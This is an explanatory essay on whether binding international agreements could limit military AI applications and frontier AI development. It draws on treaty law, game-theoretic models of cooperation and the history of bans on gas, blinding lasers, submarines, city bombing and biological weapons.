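# Conditions for binding international agreements on AI: low-stakes applications and frontier development

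## What a binding agreement is and what counts as success

A binding international agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. Governments have used these agreements for more than a century to limit weapons, including expanding bullets, battleships, poison gas and nuclear missiles. Diplomats and researchers now ask whether similar agreements could limit particular military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and the development of the most capable AI systems.

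Leading powers, the states whose participation decides whether a limit has any effect, have often agreed to give up weapons they could do without and kept those they valued. For the most capable AI, the leading powers are chiefly the United States and China. Whether they would do the same with AI is hard to discuss without some treaty law, because a government can sign a treaty and still be obliged to do very little.

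### Joining and leaving a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on how states make and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". An agreement can therefore be binding whether it is called a convention, a charter or a protocol, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. A protocol often adds specific duties to a broader parent treaty. For example, the first protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans weapons that leave undetectable fragments in the body.

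A state usually joins a treaty by signing the text and later ratifying it, which declares to the other states its consent to be bound. Where a treaty calls for ratification, signature alone does not bind the state to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A government can use the time between signing and ratification to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state that missed the signing can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties also let a state enter a reservation, which exempts it from a particular provision.

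US law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly, for an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate approves and the president then ratifies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), such treaties account for less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without that Senate vote. An AI agreement could in principle take this form, although the courts have never settled whether an executive agreement can always replace a treaty.

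Even after a state ratifies a treaty, its obligations do not begin until the treaty enters into force, usually on conditions set in the text. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter condition, since all 44 states it names must ratify. Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 have not. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

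Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, who may not use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It places no duties on states that haven't joined. Parties can usually leave. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, requires six months' notice. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left on 10 January 2026, as UNN reported in *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026).

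A binding treaty need not be permanent. If it has an exit clause, the other parties can count mainly on some warning before one leaves. Without such a clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one side of a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it. Some treaties expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in February 2026.

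### Declarations and understandings between leaders

A treaty differs from a political declaration in that its parties meant to create legal duties. The word "declaration" often signals that the parties had no such intent, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, so one has to look at the intent in each case.

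Leaders sometimes say plainly whether they intend an agreement to be binding. Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Putin then said that it would force nobody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Two months earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. That agreement gives the two governments a way to talk in a crisis but does not limit any AI system. Trump told reporters right afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

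Nonbinding instruments can still influence what states do. They can create political and moral pressure to comply, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they sometimes serve as drafts for later binding agreements. States have also restrained themselves without any agreed text, each holding back as long as the other did.

### Consensus and majority

Negotiators need a rule for adopting a text. Under consensus, which the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons use, a text passes only if no participating state objects. Majority rule allows a text to pass over objections. The default at an international conference is two-thirds of the states present and voting.

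Consensus gives every leading power a veto, so negotiations tend to produce either a text that all of them can accept or no text at all. In November 2026 the CCW's parties gave experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) but left its legal nature open. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

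Adopting a treaty by majority vote stops a single state from blocking the text, but it can't make that state join. Governments negotiated the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, and India blocked it there. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, the date given in Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. India has still not signed, and the treaty cannot enter into force until India and 43 other specific states ratify it.

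Some treaties use different voting rules for different decisions. A simple majority of parties was enough to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, but amending it requires a majority that includes every party with nuclear weapons.

### What arms control covers

Arms control refers to agreements, explicit or tacit, by which states limit weapons. It implies restraint on more than one side, so the disarmament of a defeated country does not count. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists the main aims of arms control as making war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for.

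Agreements can limit a weapon at almost any stage of its life, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of past attempts to restrain weapons and their lessons for military AI. The test ban restricts research and development, because a state that cannot test has trouble perfecting a new warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts spread and possession by barring states with nuclear weapons from transferring them and the other parties from acquiring them. The landmine convention bans production, stockpiling, transfer and use. Other agreements allow a weapon but cap the number, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did by fixing ratios between the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let states keep stocks of it.

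Most of these limits raise the problem of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. Sometimes this is done through inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities, but does not require this of its nuclear-armed parties. In other cases, governments rely on their own intelligence services.

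### Three things an AI agreement could limit

"An AI treaty" could mean at least three quite different things.

An application is a particular use of AI, such as selecting targets or advising on a nuclear launch. A rule on an application might prohibit AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch without a human decision.

Frontier development is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A rule on it might forbid any training run above a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models.

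Frontier deployment is the release or use of those models. A rule could bar companies from releasing a model until outside testers have checked whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

The rule on nuclear launch resembles older limits on the use of weapons and leaves a state free to use the same model for everything else. The compute rule is closer to a test ban, since it prevents a capability from being developed and so rules out every civilian and military benefit it might have brought. The release rule falls somewhere between the two, and it would not cover a model that a company trains but never releases.

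Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is general-purpose and widely available, but that limits on specific military uses may be possible. This conclusion about applications does not necessarily apply to frontier training, where an agreement would have to limit a handful of very large projects.

### The claim under examination

A state's stake in a limit is the security, wealth or influence it expects to lose by accepting the limit. The rest of the discussion examines the claim that binding agreements succeed where the leading powers have little at stake, and fail or never come about where they have a lot.

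*Arms Control and Arms Race* summarises a view long held by critics of arms control, that agreements come most easily when they are least needed, either because relations are calm or because rivals already think the weapon is of little use. Either condition can lower the stakes. The standard example is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their deployed strategic nuclear weapons by 30 to 40 percent. They had been unable to agree on such cuts during the Cold War. The weapons were still useful in 1991, but the two governments had less to fear from each other, so each expected to lose less by holding fewer.

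Defenders of arms control reply that negotiation can also lower the stakes over time, by teaching rivals about each other and deflating exaggerated fears. Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most and that most successful bans cover weapons that aren't very effective. But they add that a state also wants to restrain its enemy's use of a weapon, and that this can outweigh its desire to keep its own.

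The argument can also become circular. If the only evidence that a state had little at stake is that it signed, the claim can never be shown to be wrong. The evidence has to be independent of the signing, such as what the state was building and deploying before the talks, or what its military planners said they needed.

### Four tests of success

"Success" needs the same care, since people use the word for at least four different outcomes:

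1. Negotiators agree on a text.
2. The leading powers join, meaning that they ratify and the treaty enters into force for them.
3. Those powers behave differently from how they would have behaved without the treaty.
4. The difference lasts, including after the limit starts to cost them something.

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful when it restrains behaviour, even if only for a time. This is close to the third test, which is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what states would have done without the agreement.

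The nuclear test ban treaty met the first criterion but not the second. Yet fewer than twelve of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 took place in the past three decades, according to a count given in 2026 by the head of the treaty's organisation. The treaty probably deserves some credit for that, but it is difficult to say how much because Washington and Moscow had both stopped testing before it was drafted.

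The landmine convention also fails the second test, because the United States, Russia and China never joined. States that did join changed their behavior, and demining under the convention has removed hundreds of thousands of mines. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it riskier to go without mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, the last of them in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

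An agreement can also do well on the first two tests and badly on the others. Suppose the United States and China negotiate a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed amount of compute, with an exit clause copied from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both countries sign and ratify it, and it enters into force. But the ceiling is ten times higher than the largest run that any company in either country plans for the next three years, so companies train the models they had already planned and the treaty changes nothing. In the fourth year, a company in one of the countries wants to exceed the ceiling. Its government declares that the other side's progress in AI has jeopardised its supreme interests, gives three months' notice and leaves, without ever having broken the treaty.

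## Why agreement is easier when less depends on it

States find it easy to accept a limit that none of them plans to reach. Scholars have offered several explanations for why states so often write treaties of this kind, including hostility between the states that most need limits, the burden of enforcing a demanding treaty, and the temptation to let other states do the work. These explanations overlap, but they differ on what it means for little to depend on an agreement, and some apply better than others to military rivals.

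### Gray's arms control paradox

Critics of arms control argue that agreements come most easily when they are least needed. The strategist Colin Gray gave a reason in *House of Cards* (1992), where he described an arms control paradox in which the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting the weapons they would use. He concluded that arms control has never worked and never can. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) gives Britain and France as the opposite case, because the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with them.

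Trachtenberg, a former US defence official, applies the argument to Russia and China. He thinks both want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so American offers of "stability" have little appeal for them. On this view, a rival signs an agreement only to gain an advantage. His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide missile defences. US officials expected that Moscow would see less need for a large offensive force once American cities were vulnerable to attack. Instead, the largest Soviet build-up of missiles aimed at US forces came after the treaty. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), published by the think tank where Trachtenberg is vice president, credits a new book by a scholar named Dodge with finding the same disappointment across a century of American practice.

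Whether Gray is right depends partly on where the hostility comes from. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control aims to make war less likely, a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. If two states are hostile because they want the same territory, a limit on missiles doesn't settle the dispute, and Gray's pessimism seems justified. But if part of the hostility is fear of the other side's weapons, a limit removes some of the cause.

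In *No Losers*, Perkovich sides with the defenders of arms control on this point. He cites a secret January 1967 letter from President Lyndon Johnson to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more offensive weapons, that Moscow would then feel compelled to do the same, and that both countries would spend colossal sums without becoming much safer. Perkovich credits the letter with starting the process that led to the ABM Treaty and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

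The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the ABM Treaty and the first SALT agreement in the middle of the Cold War, so Gray's paradox is false if it means that hostile states cannot agree at all. Gray's defenders can answer that these agreements restrained very little. That claim is more modest, and one can test it by examining how much a treaty changed.

### Compliance and depth

States seem to keep most of their treaties, even though other states rarely punish breaches. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, took this as a reason to put less emphasis on punishment. They assumed that states generally tend to comply, and argued that many breaches come from causes other than calculated cheating, such as vague wording or a government's lack of capacity. If so, clearer rules, technical help and consultation should do more good than sanctions.

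Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that the good record of compliance might only show that states choose treaties they can easily keep. In their analogy, a school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears about as few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier pieces.

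A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues use a model of trade to explain why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree on equal cuts. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a set number of periods. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a country gains by cheating, so the longer the punishment has to last. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

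The nuclear agreements of the 1970s fit this account well. The first SALT agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. Both countries could add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let each side put multiple warheads on more of its missiles, so the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent.

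Downs and colleagues were less sure how to interpret the treaties from the end of the Cold War. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 strategic arms treaty called for large reductions without provisions for punishment, so they look like counterexamples. But their depth depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without them, which is hard to estimate because its political system was disappearing.

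The article also has evidence that enforcement can make a deeper agreement work. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because a missing tank is also much easier to detect than a discharge at sea.

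Downs and colleagues also do not accept that most breaches are innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, for example, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent heavier than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording.

Chayes and Chayes wrote three years before this critique, but much of their article works as a reply to it. They argue that officials may change their view of the national interest while a position is being negotiated, so a state does not arrive with fixed interests and accept only what already suits it. In the United States, for example, a position on arms control has to pass through the State and Defense Departments, the military chiefs, the intelligence agencies and the White House, and then through talks with the other side. A weak treaty that critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator may also be the start of more serious attention to a problem,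 because parties can tighten it later.

They add that an action has worse consequences when a treaty forbids it. Without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defence system would have led to a limited American response, such as a similar system. A Soviet system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked a broadly hostile reaction and damaged cooperation for years.

This last argument applies more to breaking a treaty than to leaving one lawfully. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. Russia was complying at the time, according to Perkovich.

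Downs and colleagues make the stronger argument about what compliance rates show. *On Compliance* itself gives a supporting example in a footnote. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The argument that modest treaties can deepen over time is harder to dismiss. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, tightened it into a near-total ban on 20 substances. But it is hard to predict which shallow treaties will deepen, and Downs and colleagues suspect that few will unless enforcement also improves.

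### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that this debate failed to separate two problems. A state can break a treaty it has joined, which international law forbids. It can also legally stay out and benefit from other states' restraint, which economists call free riding.

Barrett wanted to know when an agreement could be self-enforcing, meaning that every party prefers to keep it although no higher authority can compel it to. His model has N identical states. In each round, every state either cooperates, for example by cutting a pollutant, or defects by carrying on as before. If z is the number of states that cooperate, the payoffs are:

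- for a defector, bz
- for a cooperator, −c + dz

The cost of cooperating is c. Each cooperating state adds b to the payoff of every defector and d to the payoff of every cooperator, including itself. Barrett assumes that c > d ≥ b > 0. Since c is larger than d, a state that cooperates alone takes a net loss. He also restricts the values so that defecting always gives a state a higher payoff in a single round, whatever the others do, even though every state would be better off if all of them cooperated. The result is a prisoners' dilemma with many players.

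If the states play only once, they all defect and get 0. They can cooperate when the game repeats, because each state can make its cooperation depend on what the others did in earlier rounds. Under the harshest such strategy, known as "grim", a single violation ends cooperation forever. In theory, this deters cheating among any number of states, provided they care enough about future rounds.

But governments can renegotiate. After a violation, every state would get 0, whereas resuming cooperation would give each of them −c + dN. They would all prefer to resume, and a state considering cheating would know this in advance. Barrett therefore counts a punishment as credible only if the states that have to carry it out would not collectively prefer to forgive the violation.

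He uses a milder strategy called Getting Even. A state that has defected for one round must then cooperate for one round while all the others defect. Whether the others will go through with this depends on a simple comparison:

1. During the punishment only the violator cooperates, so z = 1 and each punishing state gets b.
2. If the punishing states forgive the violator and everyone cooperates, z = N and each state gets −c + dN.
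3. They will therefore punish only if b ≥ −c + dN.
4. Rearranging this gives N ≤ (b + c)/d.

When N is above this limit, the other states would rather forgive than punish, so the threat of punishment deters nobody. Barrett proves in an appendix that no other strategy allows a larger number under the same assumptions.

The limit varies enormously with the payoffs. The table applies two of his sets of numbers to a world of 150 states.

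| | b = d = 3, c = 4 | b = d = 1, c = 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each state if all 150 cooperate | −4 + (3 × 150) = 446 | −149 + (1 × 150) = 1 |
| Payoff to each state while punishing a violator | 3 | 1 |
| Limit on N, (b + c)/d | 7/3 | 150 |
| Most states that can sustain full cooperation | 2 | 150 |

With the first set of numbers, full cooperation would be worth 446 to each state. To punish a violator, the others would have to accept 3 instead of 446 for a round, and they wouldn't do it. Cooperation fails even in a group of three states, because each would get 5 by forgiving and only 3 by punishing. With the second set, each state gets 1 from full cooperation and also gets 1 while punishing. States lose nothing by punishing, so all 150 can keep cooperating.

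Barrett concludes that the international system is least able to sustain cooperation when the world needs it most. For full cooperation to hold, the gains have to be small compared with the other payoffs, but they can be large in absolute terms. Under the condition in step 3, each state's gain from full cooperation can be no larger than b, the benefit that one cooperating state provides to one defector. If we multiplied every number in the second case by a million, each state would gain a million and all 150 could still cooperate.

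In Barrett's model, the universal agreement requires the larger sacrifice from each state. A state that switches from defecting to cooperating, while the others carry on as before, loses 1 in the first case and 148 in the second, where the agreement is universal. The result therefore supports the claim that agreement is easier when states have less to gain from it jointly, not that it is easier when each state has a low stake.

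To see whether better compliance would help, Barrett builds a second version in which every state that joins a treaty automatically keeps it, as Chayes and Chayes might hope. States first decide whether to join, and the members then choose jointly whether to cooperate. Even perfect compliance makes little difference, because so few states have a reason to join. With the first set of numbers, two states join and cooperate, and each gets 2, while the other 148 stay out and get 6 each. A third state would get only 5 if it joined, so it doesn't. The world's total is 892, out of a possible 66,900.

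### The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer, so it looks like a counterexample. Barrett argues that it succeeded because industrial countries had so much to gain from a ban that each would have wanted one even if no other country had followed.

The evidence for this is strongest for the United States, which had banned the main group of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from aerosol cans in the late 1970s. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits and $21 billion in costs, according to *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a UN Food and Agriculture Organization chapter that applies Barrett's theory to real treaties. If the United States had taken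 on the same obligations alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion.

Poorer countries had less reason to act, and manufacturers could have moved production to countries outside the treaty. The parties set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. To discourage manufacturers from moving, they restricted trade with countries that stayed out, both in the chemicals and in products that contained them. These restrictions also gave those countries a reason to join. The threat to cut off trade was credible, unlike a threat to start damaging the ozone layer again, because the parties could cut off trade without giving up the treaty's benefits.

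Downs and colleagues also class the protocol as shallow, since most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it. That may go a little too far for the treaty as a whole, because other countries' participation was worth an extra $2,200 billion to the United States.

Other industrial countries, acting in their own interest, would have produced some of that value anyway. The rest depended on the countries that joined because of the fund and the trade measures. The protocol was probably deeper for them, meaning that it required a larger change from what they would have done otherwise.

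The Montreal Protocol also fits Barrett's conclusion better than it fits his model. In the model, no state gains by cooperating alone, but the United States apparently did.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for a group of developed countries. Some delegates had hoped the climate negotiations would follow the Montreal model, and the two texts are similar in several ways. But Barrett noted that Kyoto lacked a mechanism to deter free riding, such as Montreal's trade restrictions. He also doubted that skilful negotiation could make up for less favourable payoffs. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

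### How far the model applies

The pessimistic result goes back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which used two models and found in both that agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Later researchers mostly agreed, but they tended to use similar equations.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, examined the version in which countries first decide whether to join and the members then choose how much pollution to cut. They traced the pessimism to earlier papers' assumption that, as a country cuts more, the cost of cutting one more tonne rises at a steady or increasing rate. Under that assumption, and if each tonne cut brings the same benefit, no stable agreement has more than three members. If the cost rises at a steady rate, the number is exactly three. By their formula,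 three members in a world of 150 countries would capture about 0.05 percent of the possible gain.

An agreement of any size can be stable if the cost of cutting an extra tonne of emissions starts to level off. This could happen when a country has several technologies to choose from, for example if it can replace coal with gas and then with solar power. But the levelling off may have to be extreme. In one example, an agreement with N members requires the cost curve to become (N − 2)² times flatter beyond a certain point, which is 64 times for ten countries and about 22,000 times for 150. An agreement with only three members is also stable in this example, so countries could still get stuck at that size.

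Karp and Simon show that the pessimistic result does not always hold, but they do not show that large agreements are likely. They also did not test Barrett's repeated game, so the limit of (b + c)/d still holds for the payoffs he chose, though other payoffs might give a different limit. The FAO likewise warns, in its account of Barrett's earlier models, that the results can depend crucially on the form of the equations.

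In Barrett's model, two patient states can always sustain full cooperation, however much they gain from it. This may be the model's most important result for arms control, because it means the pessimism about global treaties does not carry over to a problem that depends mainly on two powers, as a race to build frontier AI might. The result follows from Barrett's assumption that defecting pays even when the other state cooperates, which requires b to be greater than −c + 2d, or equivalently (b + c)/d to be greater than 2.

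Small groups of countries have sometimes reached demanding agreements. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) banned hunting fur seals at sea, which had nearly wiped them out. In return, Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, gave Japan and Canada a share of their own harvest. If one party broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the whole treaty, and a return to unrestricted hunting would probably have hurt them all.

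The two-state result, however, depends on how patient the states are. With the first set of numbers, each of two cooperating states gets 2 per round. A state that cheats gets 3 in that round and −1 in the next, when the other state punishes it. Compared with cooperating, it gains 1 now and loses 3 later, so cheating benefits it only if it values the next round at less than a third of the present one. Most governments are probably more patient than that. But the calculation assumes that the other state can still punish cheating, which might not be true if one round of cheating produced a lasting military lead.

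Barrett's other assumptions suit pollution better than weapons. His model treats states as identical, but military rivals often differ in what they have and what they fear. Cooperation in the model provides a public good, a benefit that no state can deny to others. Each state also cares only about its own payoff, while rivals in arms or AI care about being ahead as well.

Suppose that two states each subtract half of their rival's payoff from their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth only 1 to each, while cheating for a round is worth 3.5. A state now gains by cheating if it values the next round at less than about 70 percent of the present one, up from a third before. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 0, the same as mutual defection, and neither has any reason to agree.

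## Which weapons states have agreed to give up

Models such as Barrett's can show why states might avoid demanding agreements, but we need the historical record to tell whether governments keep the weapons they value and give up the rest. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from the crossbow to cluster munitions, and ask why some worked.

### What makes a weapon easier to limit

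They build on two earlier sets of criteria, both from scholars of the law of war. Sean Watts identified six features of a weapon that affect whether states will regulate it:

- Effectiveness: states resist limits on a weapon that reaches targets nothing else can reach, or that ensures dominance.
- Novelty: the record is mixed. Governments tried to regulate bombing from the air when it was new but resisted regulating submarines.
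- Deployment: armed forces rarely give up a weapon they have already built into their operations.
- Medical compatibility: a weapon is harder to ban if military hospitals can already treat the wounds it causes.
- Disruptiveness: powerful states often try to suppress weapons that could upset the existing order, though Watts thinks they rarely succeed.
- Notoriety: public disgust and organised campaigns make a limit more likely.

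Rebecca Crootof looked only at outright bans and listed eight factors that affect how likely they are. States are more likely to ban a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. They are less likely to ban one that has proved useful in war or is the only way to do a particular job. A ban is also more likely if it is narrow and clear, if an earlier treaty covers a similar subject, and if the public and advocacy groups support it, although Crootof considers public opinion far from decisive. The last factor is how many states support the ban, and which ones.

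Scharre and Lamberth reduce all this to desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want the limit, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, meaning its cruelty, its danger to civilians or its tendency to destabilise. Feasibility is whether the limit could work, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to take part.

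Like Scharre and Lamberth, Watts and Crootof give military value the most weight in explaining which weapons states give up. Nuclear weapons, for example, are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them consider them uniquely effective and have kept them.

### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, armies were close to having lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned such weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them. The United States, Russia and China joined the ban, and no country has deployed a blinding laser since.

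The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the ban depends on a laser's intended purpose, not on technical details such as its power. Negotiators therefore did not have to predict how the technology would develop.

Armies gave up very little when states banned weapons that permanently blind soldiers. Such weapons would have some military value, but the ban allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have much the same effect in battle.

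### Poison gas

States first banned gas weapons in 1899, before they knew what gas could do, when a conference at The Hague prohibited projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. France tried tear gas grenades within weeks of the start of the First World War, and Germany fired thousands of shells filled with chemical irritants at British and Russian troops, all to little effect. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued correctly that the Hague rule covered only projectiles, but it had already broken the rule with its earlier shells.

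Britain soon retaliated with chlorine, and by the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Yet gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, because it killed few troops who had protective equipment.

In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas again. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975. When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons, and Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. The major powers hardly used these weapons on the battlefield, although Japan used some gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, but it did not use gas against armies that could retaliate with it.

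Law doesn't seem to explain this restraint, since the United States held back without having ratified the protocol. Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason is that each side expected retaliation and saw little to gain. Britain, for instance, planned to use gas if Germany invaded, but only against captured ports, because explosives would work better on the beaches.

The rule's simplicity also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom.

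The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned production and stockpiling. By 2022 its parties had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks under inspection. But Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, used gas before and after his country joined, often against civilians who had no masks and no means of retaliating.

### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the 1899 conference. Many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, mainly those of countries that could not afford large navies, and the conference voted the ban down. Submarines still had to follow rules written for surface ships, which required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and then bring the crew to safety. This was close to impossible for a submarine, because it relies on stealth, is very vulnerable on the surface and has no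 room for another ship's crew.

German submarines nevertheless followed the rules at the start of the First World War. Britain had begun to arm its merchant ships in 1913 and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. After Britain blockaded Germany, Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States then proposed that neither side use submarines against merchant ships except to stop and search them. Germany accepted but Britain refused. After two years of intermittent restraint, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, hoping to break the stalemate.

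Governments then restated the old rules in treaties in 1930 and 1936, without solving the problem. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, but this lasted only weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Efforts to protect cities from bombing had a similar history. In 1907 states agreed not to attack undefended towns "by whatever means", which included aircraft. But between the wars, British air planners came to believe that bombing could break a country's morale and end a war quickly, and Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, argued that the effect on morale was twenty times the physical damage, apparently without evidence. Lawyers drafted detailed rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never formally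 adopted them.

In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Poland had little ability to strike back. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and allowed no one else to order what he called terror attacks. Then on 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany launched the Blitz, and each side went on to bomb the other's civilians deliberately.

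Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, anger and complicated rules for this collapse more than any calculation of advantage. The rules allowed attacks on military targets in or near cities, but bombers of the time could not hit such targets accurately, so each side could mistake the other's errors for escalation. This explanation is persuasive for the summer of 1940, but it may understate how much Britain's earlier faith in bombing mattered, since an air force built to attack cities would have given up a great deal under a total ban.

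### Biological weapons and treaties without inspection

The Geneva Protocol had also banned the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 added a ban on developing, producing and stockpiling them. The United States had little to lose by joining, since it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little need for them when it had nuclear weapons.

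The Soviet Union joined too, while secretly building the second generation of a huge biological weapons programme that continued into the 1990s. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it evidently valued biological weapons, so a state's signature does not prove that it had little at stake. A government that intends to cheat can give up little by joining a treaty without inspection, because it keeps its own weapons while its rivals give up theirs. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) reports that major powers blocked a proposal to add verification to the convention in 2001.

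Many other agreements also lack oversight. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, and sorted them into four levels:

1. Verified compliance, where an independent body has the right to check what states report.
2. Demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks.
3. Consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them.
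4. No oversight at all.

The last group was the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of the trust that had existed briefly around the end of the Cold War.

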